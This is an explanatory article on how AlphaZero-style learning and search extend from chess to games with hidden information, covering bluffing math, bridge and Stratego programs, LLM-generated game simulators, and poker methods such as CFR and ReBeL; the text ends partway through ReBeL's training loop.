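# From chess to complex strategy games: how learned agents cope with hidden information, cards, long games and interlocking trade-offs

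## How AlphaZero learns, and what it takes from chess

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and became stronger at each than any human. The AI company DeepMind presented it in December 2017. It started with random moves and was given only the rules, with no human games to copy. Chess, shogi and Go share features that most strategy games lack. In poker and Stratego, each player hides something from the other. In StarCraft, both sides act at the same time, and a game of Civilization lasts hundreds of turns. How well AlphaZero's method works in such games depends on which parts of it need a game like chess.

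Since the 1950s, the two main parts of a chess program have been tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations, and an evaluation function, which gives a number to each position at the end of the look-ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The design worked poorly for Go. Programs for that game improved first with Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, which samples promising continuations instead of trying them all, and then with neural networks that learned to judge positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined the two and beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaZero is a simpler and more general descendant of AlphaGo.

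### The training loop

AlphaZero uses a single neural network that takes a position as input and gives two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. A rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation is called a policy. The second, v, estimates the final result as a number between −1 and 1, where a loss is −1, a draw is 0 and a win is +1. The expected final result from a given point under stated policies (here, the program's own play for both sides) is called a value. Before training, both outputs are noise.

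The program does not play straight from p. Before each move it runs a set of simulated continuations from the current position, and at every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention, which Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, write as

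U = c · P · √N_all / (1 + N)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N counts the simulations that have already taken it, N_all counts the simulations through all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Early simulations therefore go where the network points. Later ones drift towards moves that have turned out well. When a simulation arrives at a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and that value enters the average of every move on the path. At the end the program counts how many simulations went through each first move. Those counts, turned into probabilities, form a second policy, π.

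The search's move probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's own, p, and the method depends on that difference. Zhou and Riis give an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, in which White can force checkmate in two moves by giving up the queen. The network alone gave a knight move a probability of 61% and the queen sacrifice 16%. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 positions and had found the mate after 15.

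Next comes self-play, training in which an agent (a program that chooses moves) learns from games against itself or its own earlier versions. AlphaZero picks the moves for both sides from π until the game ends with a result z. Each position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the search's choices π and the result z. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, adjust the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

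l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third keeps the weights small. The updated network then plays the next games. Its better guesses improve the search, which gives the network better targets to train on. The only outside information used is the rules and the result of each game.

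DeepMind ran this for 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and another 64 training the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, after about four hours. It then played Stockfish 100 games at a minute a move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. With almost the same settings, it won 90 of 100 shogi games against Elmo, the champion program, losing eight, and beat an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 games to 40.

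Stockfish has added a neural network since those 2017 results, and by August 2021 Stockfish 14 was rated 180 points above Stockfish 8, according to Zhou and Riis. AlphaZero's lasting result is that one procedure worked for three games with very little adjustment.

### What chess supplies

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as starting from a blank slate (*tabula rasa*). In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2018) argues that this claims too much, because the programmers built in the rules, the structure of the board and the tree search rather than having the program learn them from experience. He contrasts it with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which received only the screen, the score and the joystick moves, and had no search. Marcus is arguing about how much knowledge a mind needs at the start, but his list is also useful to anyone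 applying AlphaZero to a different game, because some of the built-in parts may not exist there.

| Property of chess | What the loop does with it | What replaces it in complex strategy games |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is visible | The network sees the whole position, so one estimate of its value is enough | Hidden hands, units or stretches of map |
| Two players with opposed interests | One number serves both sides: a gain for one is a loss for the other | Several players who may bargain, or no opponent at all |
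| Alternating moves | Each point in the search tree belongs to one player | Simultaneous orders, or play in real time |
| A fixed set of pieces | The same inputs and the same list of moves last for the whole of training | Hundreds of cards or units whose effects combine and which publishers revise |
| An exact simulator | The search can try any move and know the position that follows | Random draws, and game programs too slow for millions of trials |
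| A clear final result | The result labels every position in the game | A result that may come thousands of decisions later |

A simulator is a program that runs the rules fast enough for training or search. A chess simulator is easy to write and makes no errors. The last row covers the horizon, the number of decisions between a move and the result it affects. The loss formula still works when the horizon is long, but the result carries less information about each decision, and very little in a game with five thousand decisions.

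Chance alone is a fairly mild problem. If both players can see the dice, a search can average over the possible rolls and otherwise work much as before. Hidden information (facts about the game that one player knows and another does not) is a more serious problem, because a position may no longer have a well-defined value.

### A bluffing game with two cards

Two players each put one coin into the pot. Player 1 draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, looks at it privately, and may then bet one more coin. If player 1 doesn't bet, player 1 wins the pot with High and loses it with Low. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose the first coin, or call by adding a second. After a call, player 1 wins two coins from player 2 with High and loses two with Low. Player 1 should always bet with High, since betting can only add to the winnings. We still need to find the probability b with which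 player 1 should bluff by betting with Low, and the probability c with which player 2 should call a bet.

When player 2 sees a bet, player 1 holds either High or Low. These two possible game states form an information set, which is the set of all game states that look the same to the player who must move. Player 2 cannot fold against High and call against Low, and must choose one policy for both. In chess, every information set contains exactly one position, so the concept isn't needed.

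Take player 2's side first. High bets every time and Low bets with probability b, so a bet comes from High with probability 1/(1 + b). Folding costs one coin. Calling yields on average

−2 · 1/(1 + b) + 2 · b/(1 + b) = −2(1 − b)/(1 + b)

and this equals −1, the price of folding, when 2(1 − b) = 1 + b, which gives b = 1/3. If Low bluffs less than that, player 2 should always fold. If Low bluffs more, player 2 should always call.

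If player 1 holds the Low card, giving up loses one coin. A bluff wins one coin when player 2 folds and loses two when player 2 calls. If player 2 calls with probability c, bluffing yields (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c coins on average, which equals the −1 from giving up when c = 2/3. Player 1 should always bluff with Low if player 2 calls less often than that, and never if player 2 calls more often.

Only at b = 1/3 and c = 2/3 does neither player have a reason to move. Both policies are mixed strategies, meaning that they choose at random between moves with set probabilities. Together they form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing their own alone. Over both cards, player 1 wins on average

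½(c + 2b − 3bc)

coins a hand, which comes to 1/3 at the equilibrium. Put b = 1/3 into the formula and c drops out: player 1 then averages a third of a coin whatever player 2 does. With c = 2/3, likewise, b drops out. Equilibrium play carries this guarantee in any two-player zero-sum game, one in which a player's gain is exactly the other's loss, though it lapses once a third player sits down.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. It is how much more an opponent who knows the policy can gain against it than at equilibrium. A player 1 who never bluffs has an exploitability of 1/3, because player 2 can fold to every bet and bring player 1's average down from 1/3 to zero. A player 2 who always folds has an exploitability of 2/3, because player 1 can bet every hand and collect a full coin instead of the equilibrium average of 1/3. A player 2 who always calls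 has an exploitability of only 1/6. A win rate against weak opponents doesn't measure exploitability, because those opponents may never find the policy's weakness.

AlphaZero's loop runs into trouble with this game in two places. One is when a search has to estimate what a call is worth to player 2. The call is worth −2 if Low never bluffs, −1 if Low bluffs a third of the time, and 0 if Low always bluffs. Looking further ahead from the bet cannot settle which value is right, because the card is already dealt and no decisions remain after the call. The value depends on b, a number that describes what player 1 would have done earlier with each card, and the visible situation does not contain b. Determinization, a shortcut that guesses the card and searches as if it were visible, does not supply b either.

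Even with the right b, the search does not determine how often player 2 should call. At b = 1/3 it finds that calling and folding are both worth −1, which gives no reason to call two times in three. A chess program can break a tie between two best moves however it likes, but here a player 2 who breaks every tie by folding becomes the most exploitable player in the game.

The second problem is that training can go in circles when each player in turn learns the best response to the other's current policy. If player 1 never bluffs at first, player 2 learns always to fold. Player 1 then learns always to bluff, player 2 learns always to call, and player 1 goes back to never bluffing. Each step improves a player's results against the current opponent, but after four steps both players are back where they started. A chess program that keeps beating its predecessor is very probably getting stronger,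 but in this game such wins are not evidence of progress.

Slower learning does not stop the cycling. Raising b earns player 1 an extra ½(2 − 3c) per unit, and raising c saves player 2 ½(3b − 1) per unit. If both players keep adjusting their own probability in the profitable direction by infinitely small steps, the pair (b, c) circles (1/3, 2/3) without getting closer. With finite steps, it spirals outward until it hits the limits of 0 and 1. Something has to damp the motion, such as a penalty for straying too far from a reference policy.

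### Weak spots with everything in view

Visible information does not guarantee success either. In Nim, a children's game, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The solution has been known for more than a century. A player wins by always leaving heaps whose sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, total zero. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, because the other four total zero. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on this game. With five heaps, its value estimates were right about the winner in about 90% of positions. With six heaps, they were right in a little over 60%, and with seven in around 50%, no better than guessing, even though the seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions. From the seven-heap starting position, the program failed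 to identify any of the three winning moves in more than four million simulations.

Their explanation is that Nim depends on parity, on whether counts are odd or even. Most of a chessboard still suggests who is winning when one corner is covered, but covering one heap in Nim may leave no clue at all. A network that is roughly right therefore has little to build on, and neither does the search it guides. To check this, they removed the parity problem by giving each player separate heaps, and the same program found the best strategy within ten rounds of training. This is only limited support for the explanation, because the best strategy in the changed game is to take one counter at a time. The program was also small, with at most 100 simulations a move in training. The failure probably has more to do with representation than with self-play itself. In *NIM*, a follow-up by Riis of Queen Mary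 University of London, a network that is also given the previous position can learn a usable rule, while one given only the current board stays near chance.

Zhou and Riis distinguish two kinds of mastery, in a way that is useful well beyond Nim. A "champion" wins from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering play into familiar positions, while an "expert" finds the best move in every position that can legally arise. Self-play trains champions because the network learns mainly from positions reached in its own games. Zhou and Riis's program for five-heap Nim gave the correct opening move a probability of 97.9%, but with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 it gave 97.4% to a losing move, and four million simulations did not correct the error.

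Strong Go programs have the same kind of weakness. KataGo, an open-source program in AlphaZero's line, is far stronger than any professional in ordinary play. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reported that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, nevertheless won 14 of 15 games against it with some help. Zhou and Riis cite 2023 research in which adversarial attacks, meaning play designed to draw out a program's mistakes, also succeeded against KataGo. An opponent who looks for positions that self-play neglected can find them, even in a game with no hidden information.

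In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a series against KataGo with a two-stone handicap and a time advantage. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (September 2026) described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, a claim that Pelrine's earlier games show is too broad. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, reports that Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning, and that KataGo had cut the lead to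 11.5 points by the end.

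## Card games played by guessing the hidden cards

In bridge, the player who plays out the hand sees 26 of the 52 cards and has to work out which opponent holds each of the other 26. The most direct way to use AlphaZero's kind of search in such a game is determinization, which means guessing the hidden cards and searching as if the guess were correct. Perfect-information Monte Carlo search (PIMC) does this for many guesses and combines the results.

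The bridge program GIB, introduced in 1998, made the method's reputation. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe how it chooses a card:

1. It deals the unseen cards at random, in a way that fits the game so far, and repeats this to get a set of possible deals.
2. For each deal and each card it could play, it searches the game with all four hands open and records the score.
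3. It adds up each card's scores over all the deals and plays the card with the highest total.

Dr. Dobb's reported that the bridge program GIB, which sampled 500 deals at a time, competed with 34 of the world's best card players at a contest in France in 1998. It led at the halfway mark and finished 12th. This was a large improvement over earlier bridge programs, which had been very weak, even though GIB's method had two well-known faults.

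### Strategy fusion and non-locality

Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, analysed this kind of search using bridge and identified two errors that remain however many deals the program samples.

Strategy fusion is the easier one to show with numbers. A hidden card is red or black with equal chance. The player can stop and collect 0.6, or go on and name the colour, which pays 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Whichever card PIMC samples, the best continuation is to go on and name that card's colour, for a payoff of 1. Going on therefore averages 1 over any number of samples, against 0.6 for stopping, so the program goes on. But the real player can't see the card and must use the same policy for both colours, so going on is worth only 0.5. The search has fused two plans, one for each colour, into a plan that no player can carry out.

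The overestimate doesn't always cause a mistake. If stopping were worth 0.4, the program would be right to go on. With the original value for stopping, it would also choose correctly if the player named the colour on the first move instead of first choosing to go on. PIMC would then average the move "red" over both samples, get 0.5, and stop. The search misjudges later decisions because it requires only the first move to be the same in every sample.

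Determinization also undervalues information. Suppose the player can look at the card before naming its colour, but doing so lowers the reward by 0.1. Looking is the best option, worth 0.9. PIMC also scores it at 0.9, but ranks it below guessing without looking, because the card is already visible in every sample.

Non-locality means that a position's value can depend on parts of the game that a search from that position never reaches. In the two-card bluffing game, for example, the value of calling depends on how often player 1 bluffs. If PIMC plays as player 2 and samples High and Low equally often, calling averages 0 and folding loses 1, so it always calls. As player 1 with Low, it searches a game in which player 2 can see the card and would always call, so it never bluffs. An opponent who knows either policy can exploit it.

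### One tree for all the guesses

PIMC builds a separate search tree for each guess. Information-set Monte Carlo tree search (ISMCTS), which Cowling and colleagues introduced, builds a single tree whose nodes are information sets. Each simulation works as follows:

1. Draw one possible hidden state.
2. Move down the shared tree much as AlphaZero does, but without a network's advice and only through moves that are legal in that state.
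3. At the first position outside the tree, add a node and play random moves to the end of the game.
4. Add the result to the averages along the path, then draw a new hidden state for the next simulation.

In the red-or-black game, every simulation that goes on reaches the same node, whatever the colour of the sampled card. Naming either colour there wins half of the simulations, so the value of going on falls to about 0.5 and the search correctly chooses to stop. If the player can pay to look, the tree splits after the look because the player sees either red or black, and the search finds the option worth 0.9.

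Cowling and colleagues compared the two methods in three games. ISMCTS did better in *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game similar to Stratego, where sharing one tree let it search deeper. It also did better in a version of noughts and crosses with each player's pieces hidden from the other, where strategy fusion is especially harmful. In the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu, the two methods performed equally well. The shared tree for that game must hold the moves for every hand an opponent might have, which gives it far more branches.

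A shared tree does little to fix non-locality. In the bluffing game, player 2 has no decisions left after calling, so ISMCTS that samples the hidden states equally also scores a call at 0 and always calls. Cowling and colleagues sampled this way. They argue that players in many games seldom learn much from an opponent's moves, though they accept that poker is different. In a simplified Dou Di Zhu, even a perfect model of the opponent helped only a little.

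Other methods kept separate samples but changed how each one is played out. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays revealing the hidden facts. A delay of one decision would be enough in the red-or-black game. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank and colleagues, 1998) found that sampling solved 66% of a large set of bridge problems. The paper's own algorithm, payoff-reduction minimaxing, solved over 95% and exposed five errors in the expert book that supplied the answers.

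### Why it suits skat better than poker

If sampling fails a third of textbook problems, its success at the bridge table needs explaining. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, looked for the answer in the shape of the games. They generated small artificial games and varied three properties:

- Leaf correlation is the chance that the final move makes no difference to the result.
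- Bias is how strongly those settled endings favour one player.
- The disambiguation factor is how quickly a player's information set shrinks during play.

At each setting, PIMC played 20,000 games against an equilibrium policy. It did worst when leaf correlation was low, meaning that the last move often decided the game. Long and colleagues think this is probably because the search then finds a win still available late in every sample, so the early moves all look equally good. Bias mattered less, but very fast disambiguation helped a lot because the hidden information is soon revealed.

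They then measured the same properties in real card games. In hearts and in skat, a German game for three players, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and every card played reveals something. In artificial games with similar measurements, PIMC lost only about 0.1 points a game against equilibrium, on a scale from −1 to 1. PIMC also lost little in a test on 3,000 skat endgames. With three tricks left and the result still open, it lost 0.42 tournament points a deal against a near-equilibrium solution. Only about 15% of deals are still open at that stage, so the loss comes to about 11 points over a tournament of 180 deals. Tournament scores have a standard deviation of 778 because of luck and other differences. The test covers only the last three tricks, and errors earlier in the hand could lose more points.

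Kuhn poker, a three-card game, has the opposite profile, with no card revealed before the end and a leaf correlation of 0.5. Playing second against an equilibrium opponent, PIMC won 0.056 bets a game, exactly what equilibrium play earns. Against an opponent that knew its policy, it lost 0.166 bets a game, so its exploitability is about 0.22. Long and colleagues did not measure exploitability in skat or hearts, so the good results there show that PIMC loses little to a sound opponent, but not how much it could lose to one that tries to exploit it.

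### Adding AlphaZero's network

GIB searched with hand-built methods. *AlphaZe∗∗* (Blüml, Czech and Kersting, 2023) puts determinization inside AlphaZero's training loop, keeping the same loss function and learning from self-play. The program samples a few possible states, runs a full AlphaZero search on each to get a policy, then averages the policies and plays the most probable move.

GIB adds up values, whereas averaging policies gives each sample equal weight, however much is at stake in it. Suppose move A is better than B by 0.1 in two samples and worse by 1 in a third. Adding values favours B, but averaging policies favours A if each search settles firmly on its better move. Blüml and colleagues justify averaging policies on the grounds that values run high in samples where the agent happens to stand well, so those samples would count for too much. That argument is incomplete, because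 adding the same amount to every move in one sample doesn't change which move has the highest total. Averaging policies also doesn't cure strategy fusion, since both searches in the red-or-black game still choose to go on. When Blüml and colleagues compared the two methods in Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones, the difference was small until they used 20 samples a move.

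The main test of AlphaZe∗∗ was Barrage Stratego, a short form of Stratego with eight pieces a side and hidden ranks. Training took about 16 days on three graphics processors. With 25,000 positions in each search tree, AlphaZe∗∗ won 74% of its games against the program Asmodeus, 72% against Celsius, and 68% against both Celsius 1.1 and Vixen. With 800 positions, it won between 34% and 58%. All four opponents follow hand-written rules and come from a 2012 university programming contest. With the larger trees, AlphaZe∗∗ won 16% of its games against P2SRO, which learned by training new policies against mixtures of older ones and plays without search.

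Blüml and colleagues call their baseline, AlphaZe∗∗, "surprisingly strong", and it is strong against the four hand-written programs. P2SRO's win rates against those programs were between 65% and 81%, about the same as AlphaZe∗∗'s, so the weaker opponents did not reveal the gap between the two. AlphaZe∗∗ has an advantage when the rules change, because its search can use the new rules at once. After the researchers blocked ten squares of the board, it won about 40% of its games against P2SRO without retraining. In Barrage Stratego, AlphaZe∗∗ played better with three samples a move than with six or twelve. The researchers blame strategy fusion, in which policies from very different samples combine into a move that may suit none of them.

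*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by moving the averaging inside a single shared tree. It samples five hidden states and chooses one path through the tree for all of them, dropping any state in which a move on the path is illegal. The network evaluates each remaining state at the end of the path. MAPLE then averages the policies and the values, and passes the average value back up the tree.

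The design also limits computation, which in AlphaZero-style search depends mostly on how often the network runs. With k samples and N simulations, PIMC needs k × N evaluations. ISMCTS needs about N × d, where d is the average depth of the path, because the network's move probabilities change with each sampled state and the program must recompute them at each step of the path. MAPLE needs k × N, as PIMC does, which came to 80 evaluations a move in training.

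It also has a second network to improve the guesses, which learns to recognise complete positions that fit what the player has observed and picks the five closest of 50 candidates. Li and colleagues compared versions with and without this network in Dark Hex and Phantom Go, which is Go with the opponent's stones hidden. The table gives win rates against the same pool of opponents.

| Program | Phantom Go, 9×9 | Dark Hex, 11×11 |
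|---|---|---|
| AlphaZe∗∗ | 59% | 68% |
| MAPLE with random guesses | 77% | 61% |
| MAPLE with selected guesses | 88% | 82% |

In Phantom Go, the shared tree accounts for more than half of the gain. In Dark Hex, it did slightly worse than AlphaZe∗∗ with random guesses and improved on it only with better guesses. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger information sets on the bigger board, where a random guess is less likely to resemble the real position. The opponents were six saved versions of the three programs in the table, so the results rank these methods but don't show how they would do against strong outside players.

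### Gin rummy without search

A learned policy can also play directly, without guessing the hidden cards or looking ahead. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, compared such policies with determinized search in gin rummy. In this game, two players draw and discard to arrange ten cards into sets and runs, and a player can end the hand by "knocking" once their leftover cards total ten points or less. The researchers used a fixed, rule-based expert to grade every agent, and no agent trained against it.

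The search used an information-set tree and dealt the unseen cards again before each simulation. It beat the expert in 10% of games with 10 simulations a move and in 26% with 120. The best learned policy beat the expert in 34% of games. It was trained with a policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of moves that did better than expected. The learned policies won 66% to 69% of games against the search when it ran 60 simulations a move. They took 0.0003 seconds a move, while the search took one or two seconds.

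When the search could see the real cards, its win rate against the expert rose to between 41% and 85%. Kelidari and colleagues attribute the fair version's weakness to strategy fusion, but a shared information-set tree is meant to reduce that fault. Poor guesses are at least as plausible a cause, since the program dealt the unseen cards uniformly and didn't use the opponent's choices to infer them. The small number of simulations probably mattered too, since the win rate was still rising at 120.

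Seeing the opponent's hand did not help the learned agent. The agent trained with those cards as an extra input won 24.7% of its games against the expert, while the matching agent without them won 25.5%. The search chose better moves with this information, but this network did not learn to do so with this training.

### Simulators written by a language model

Every search method described so far needs a simulator and a way to sample hidden states, and a programmer normally writes both for each new game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them in Python. The model received the rules in plain language and records of five games. The system checked the code against those records and returned any errors to the model for correction, up to 500 times.

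For games with hidden information, the model also wrote a function that proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The system ran each proposed history through the simulator to check that it produced what the player had seen. A history that passes is possible under the simulated rules, but the check doesn't show how likely it is. An ISMCTS player using this code, with 1,000 simulations per move, then played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

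| Game | Search moves first | Search moves second |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, average payoffs | 8.90 to 3.31 | 8.80 to 4.73 |
| Leduc poker, average gain | −0.03 | +1.55 |
| Gin rummy, average gain | +120.54 | +123.00 |
| Quadranto, wins and losses | 91% and 8% | 75% and 18% |
| Hand of War, wins and losses | 35% and 56% | 33% and 62% |

Lehrach and colleagues invented the last two games so that they could not have appeared in the model's training data. Quadranto is the clearest success. The gin rummy scores are misleading because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of those games by failing to make a legal move. The search player also did badly at gin rummy, losing on average to a player making random legal moves. Its simulator got more than a fifth of the test moves wrong after 500 rounds of correction. Against the same kind of search running on the true rules, the search player forfeited 94%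 of its games. Forfeits also made up 39 of its 62 losses in Hand of War when it moved second.

In a harder test, the game records left out the hidden cards, so the model never saw a complete position. The search still won 69% and 71% of its Quadranto games, and its win rate in Hand of War rose to 41% moving first and 54% moving second. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that it may have helped that the model was free to invent a simpler description of the hidden state.

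Besides searching with the generated simulator, Lehrach and colleagues used it to train policies with PPO, the common version of policy gradient. These policies beat the search player in Bargaining and Hand of War but lost to it in Leduc poker and Quadranto.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller language models to write the same kinds of code, including the function that samples hidden histories. Checking this code remains a problem. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage of search over direct play in noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but found that a simulator that predicts moves correctly in random games may still not be good enough to play with, because those games can miss a rare rule that a strong opponent will use.

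## Poker: searching over what each player may hold

Determinization does badly in poker because a bet reveals little unless we know how often the same player would have bet with other cards. Strong poker programs therefore work out a policy for every hand a player could hold. Their basic tool is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play method introduced in 2007.

### Learning from regret

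The regret for a move is what the move would have earned minus what the player's current policy earned. CFR plays a game against itself for many rounds and adds up the regret for each move in each information set. It then chooses moves in proportion to their totals, ignoring the negative ones. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, give the two steps as

r(s, a) = v(s, a) − Σ π(s, a′) · v(s, a′)

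π_next(s, a) = R⁺(s, a) / Σ R⁺(s, a′)

where s is an information set, a is a move, v is the value of a move and π is the current policy. R is the sum of r over all rounds so far, and R⁺ is the same sum with negative totals set to zero. If no total is positive, every move gets the same probability. The second formula is known as regret matching. The values are "counterfactual" because CFR weights them by the chance that the cards and the opponent's moves lead to s, as if the player had been trying to get there.

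The two-card bluffing game is small enough to work out by hand. Here b is again the probability that player 1 bluffs with Low, and c is the probability that player 2 calls. Over two deals, one with each card, bluffing with Low is worth 1 − 3c coins to player 1, and giving up is worth −1. For player 2, calling is worth −2 + 2b and folding is worth −1 − b.

| Round | b | c | Total regret: bluff | Give up | Call | Fold |
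|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 | −2.25 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | −0.50 | +1.00 | +0.25 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1.50 | +1.00 | +0.25 | −1.00 |

In round 1, a bluff is worth −0.5 and giving up −1, so player 1's policy averages −0.75. The regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for giving up. Only bluffing has a positive total, so b becomes 1. In round 2, player 2 calls every time, so the bluff loses two coins, one more than giving up. The total regrets are now +0.25 for bluffing and +0.75 for giving up, so b becomes 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 1/4.

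The policies keep swinging, but their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium, b = 1/3 and c = 2/3. Regret matching keeps total regret from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds, T, so regret per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Suppose player 1 has averaged u coins a round and both players' regret per round is close to zero. Then no fixed policy would have earned player 1 much more than u per round against player 2's past policies. A fixed policy earns the same on average against those policies in turn as against their average, so player 1 can't earn much more than u against player 2's average policy. Likewise, no fixed policy for player 2 can hold player 1's average policy much below u. Neither player can gain much by changing, so the two averages are close to an equilibrium. The argument requires the same u for both players, so it works only in two-player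 zero-sum games.

A later version, CFR⁺, resets negative totals to zero after every round. In the table, player 2 starts folding again in round 4 under CFR⁺, but not until round 7 under plain CFR, because the total for folding has fallen so far below zero. In 2015, researchers used CFR⁺ to solve heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has a game tree of more than 10^164 nodes (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026, *PokerSkill*). No program can run CFR over all of it, so poker programs need a way to search only the part ahead.

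### A position that includes beliefs

In poker, the cards and bets that both players have seen determine a position's value only when combined with the probability of each private hand, given both players' policies. This combination is called a public belief state.

In the bluffing game, player 1 is equally likely to hold High or Low, always bets with High, and bets with Low with probability b. If b = 1/3, the probability of Low after a bet is (1/6)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 1/4. If q is the probability of Low after a bet, calling is worth 4q − 2 to player 2 and folding is worth −1, so the two are equal at q = 1/4. Because the value of calling depends on q, a value network for poker needs q as an input. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point with a three-card poker hand, where a network given only the public history has no definite value to predict.

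Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a card game with a referee to explain why this works. Each player receives one of 52 cards, which only the referee sees. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling and raising with every possible card, and the referee draws a move using the probabilities for the real one. Everyone can then update the probability of each card. The strategy of the game is unchanged, but the players no longer have any private information. The game becomes much larger, because a position now contains 104 probabilities and a single move contains 156.

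### Solving one part of the game

A search can start from a belief state, but a correct solution to a subgame (the part of the game that remains) may be wrong for the whole game. After a bet in the bluffing game, if the probability that player 1 holds Low is 1/4, always folding is a correct solution to the subgame because calling does no better. But in the full game, always folding is player 2's most exploitable policy. The subgame solution assumes that player 1's bluffing rate is fixed, when it actually depends on how player 2 will respond to a bet.

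Safe subgame solving corrects this by adding a choice at the start of the subgame. For each card, player 1 can enter the subgame or stop and collect what that card was worth under an earlier solution of the whole game. At equilibrium, a bet is worth 5/3 coins with High and −1 with Low. If player 2 calls less than two times in three, Low does better by entering, and if player 2 calls more often, High does. Player 2 can keep both cards from exceeding their earlier values only at c = 2/3, so solving the enlarged subgame recovers the right policy. The program needs only the probabilities of its own hands and the value of each hand to the opponent from the earlier solution.

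Most subgames are still too large to search to the end. Depth-limited search stops after a few moves and uses a value network to evaluate the position, as AlphaZero does, except that this network returns a value for every hand each player might hold. Each round of CFR changes the policies in the tree, which changes the beliefs about the players' hands where the search stops, so the program must run the network again at those points in every round.

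### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

Poker researchers measure results in big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Strong professionals win about five big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and partners in Prague, was the first of these programs to use a value network over beliefs. At every decision it re-solved the subgame ahead, carrying over its own hand probabilities and the opponent's values from the previous decision. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against 33 professionals and won about 49 big blinds per 100. The researchers trained its network on randomly generated situations with random beliefs, which they had solved, rather than through self-play. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning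 Go from boards with stones scattered at random. For this to work, DeepStack needed hand-designed features and expert knowledge about likely situations.

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, computed a rough policy for the whole game in advance and then solved subgames in more detail during play. It needed more than 15 million core-hours of computation. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading heads-up specialists and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The margin is smaller than DeepStack's, but the opposition was stronger. Against Dong Kim, the most successful of the four, Libratus won by 2.9 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 7.8.

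Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played six-player poker in 2019. Where its search stopped, it let each player choose among several ready-made policies for the rest of the hand, instead of using a value network. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an estimated 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. With six players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees a good result, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from these matches.

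### ReBeL: self-play with belief states

None of these three programs used search to train itself as AlphaZero does. Brown and colleagues at Facebook closed that gap with ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), which learns through the following loop:

1. Starting from a public belief state, build a tree a few moves deep.
2. Run many rounds of CFR in the tree, using the value network at its edge.
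3. Save the average value of each hand at the start of the tree as a training example for the network.
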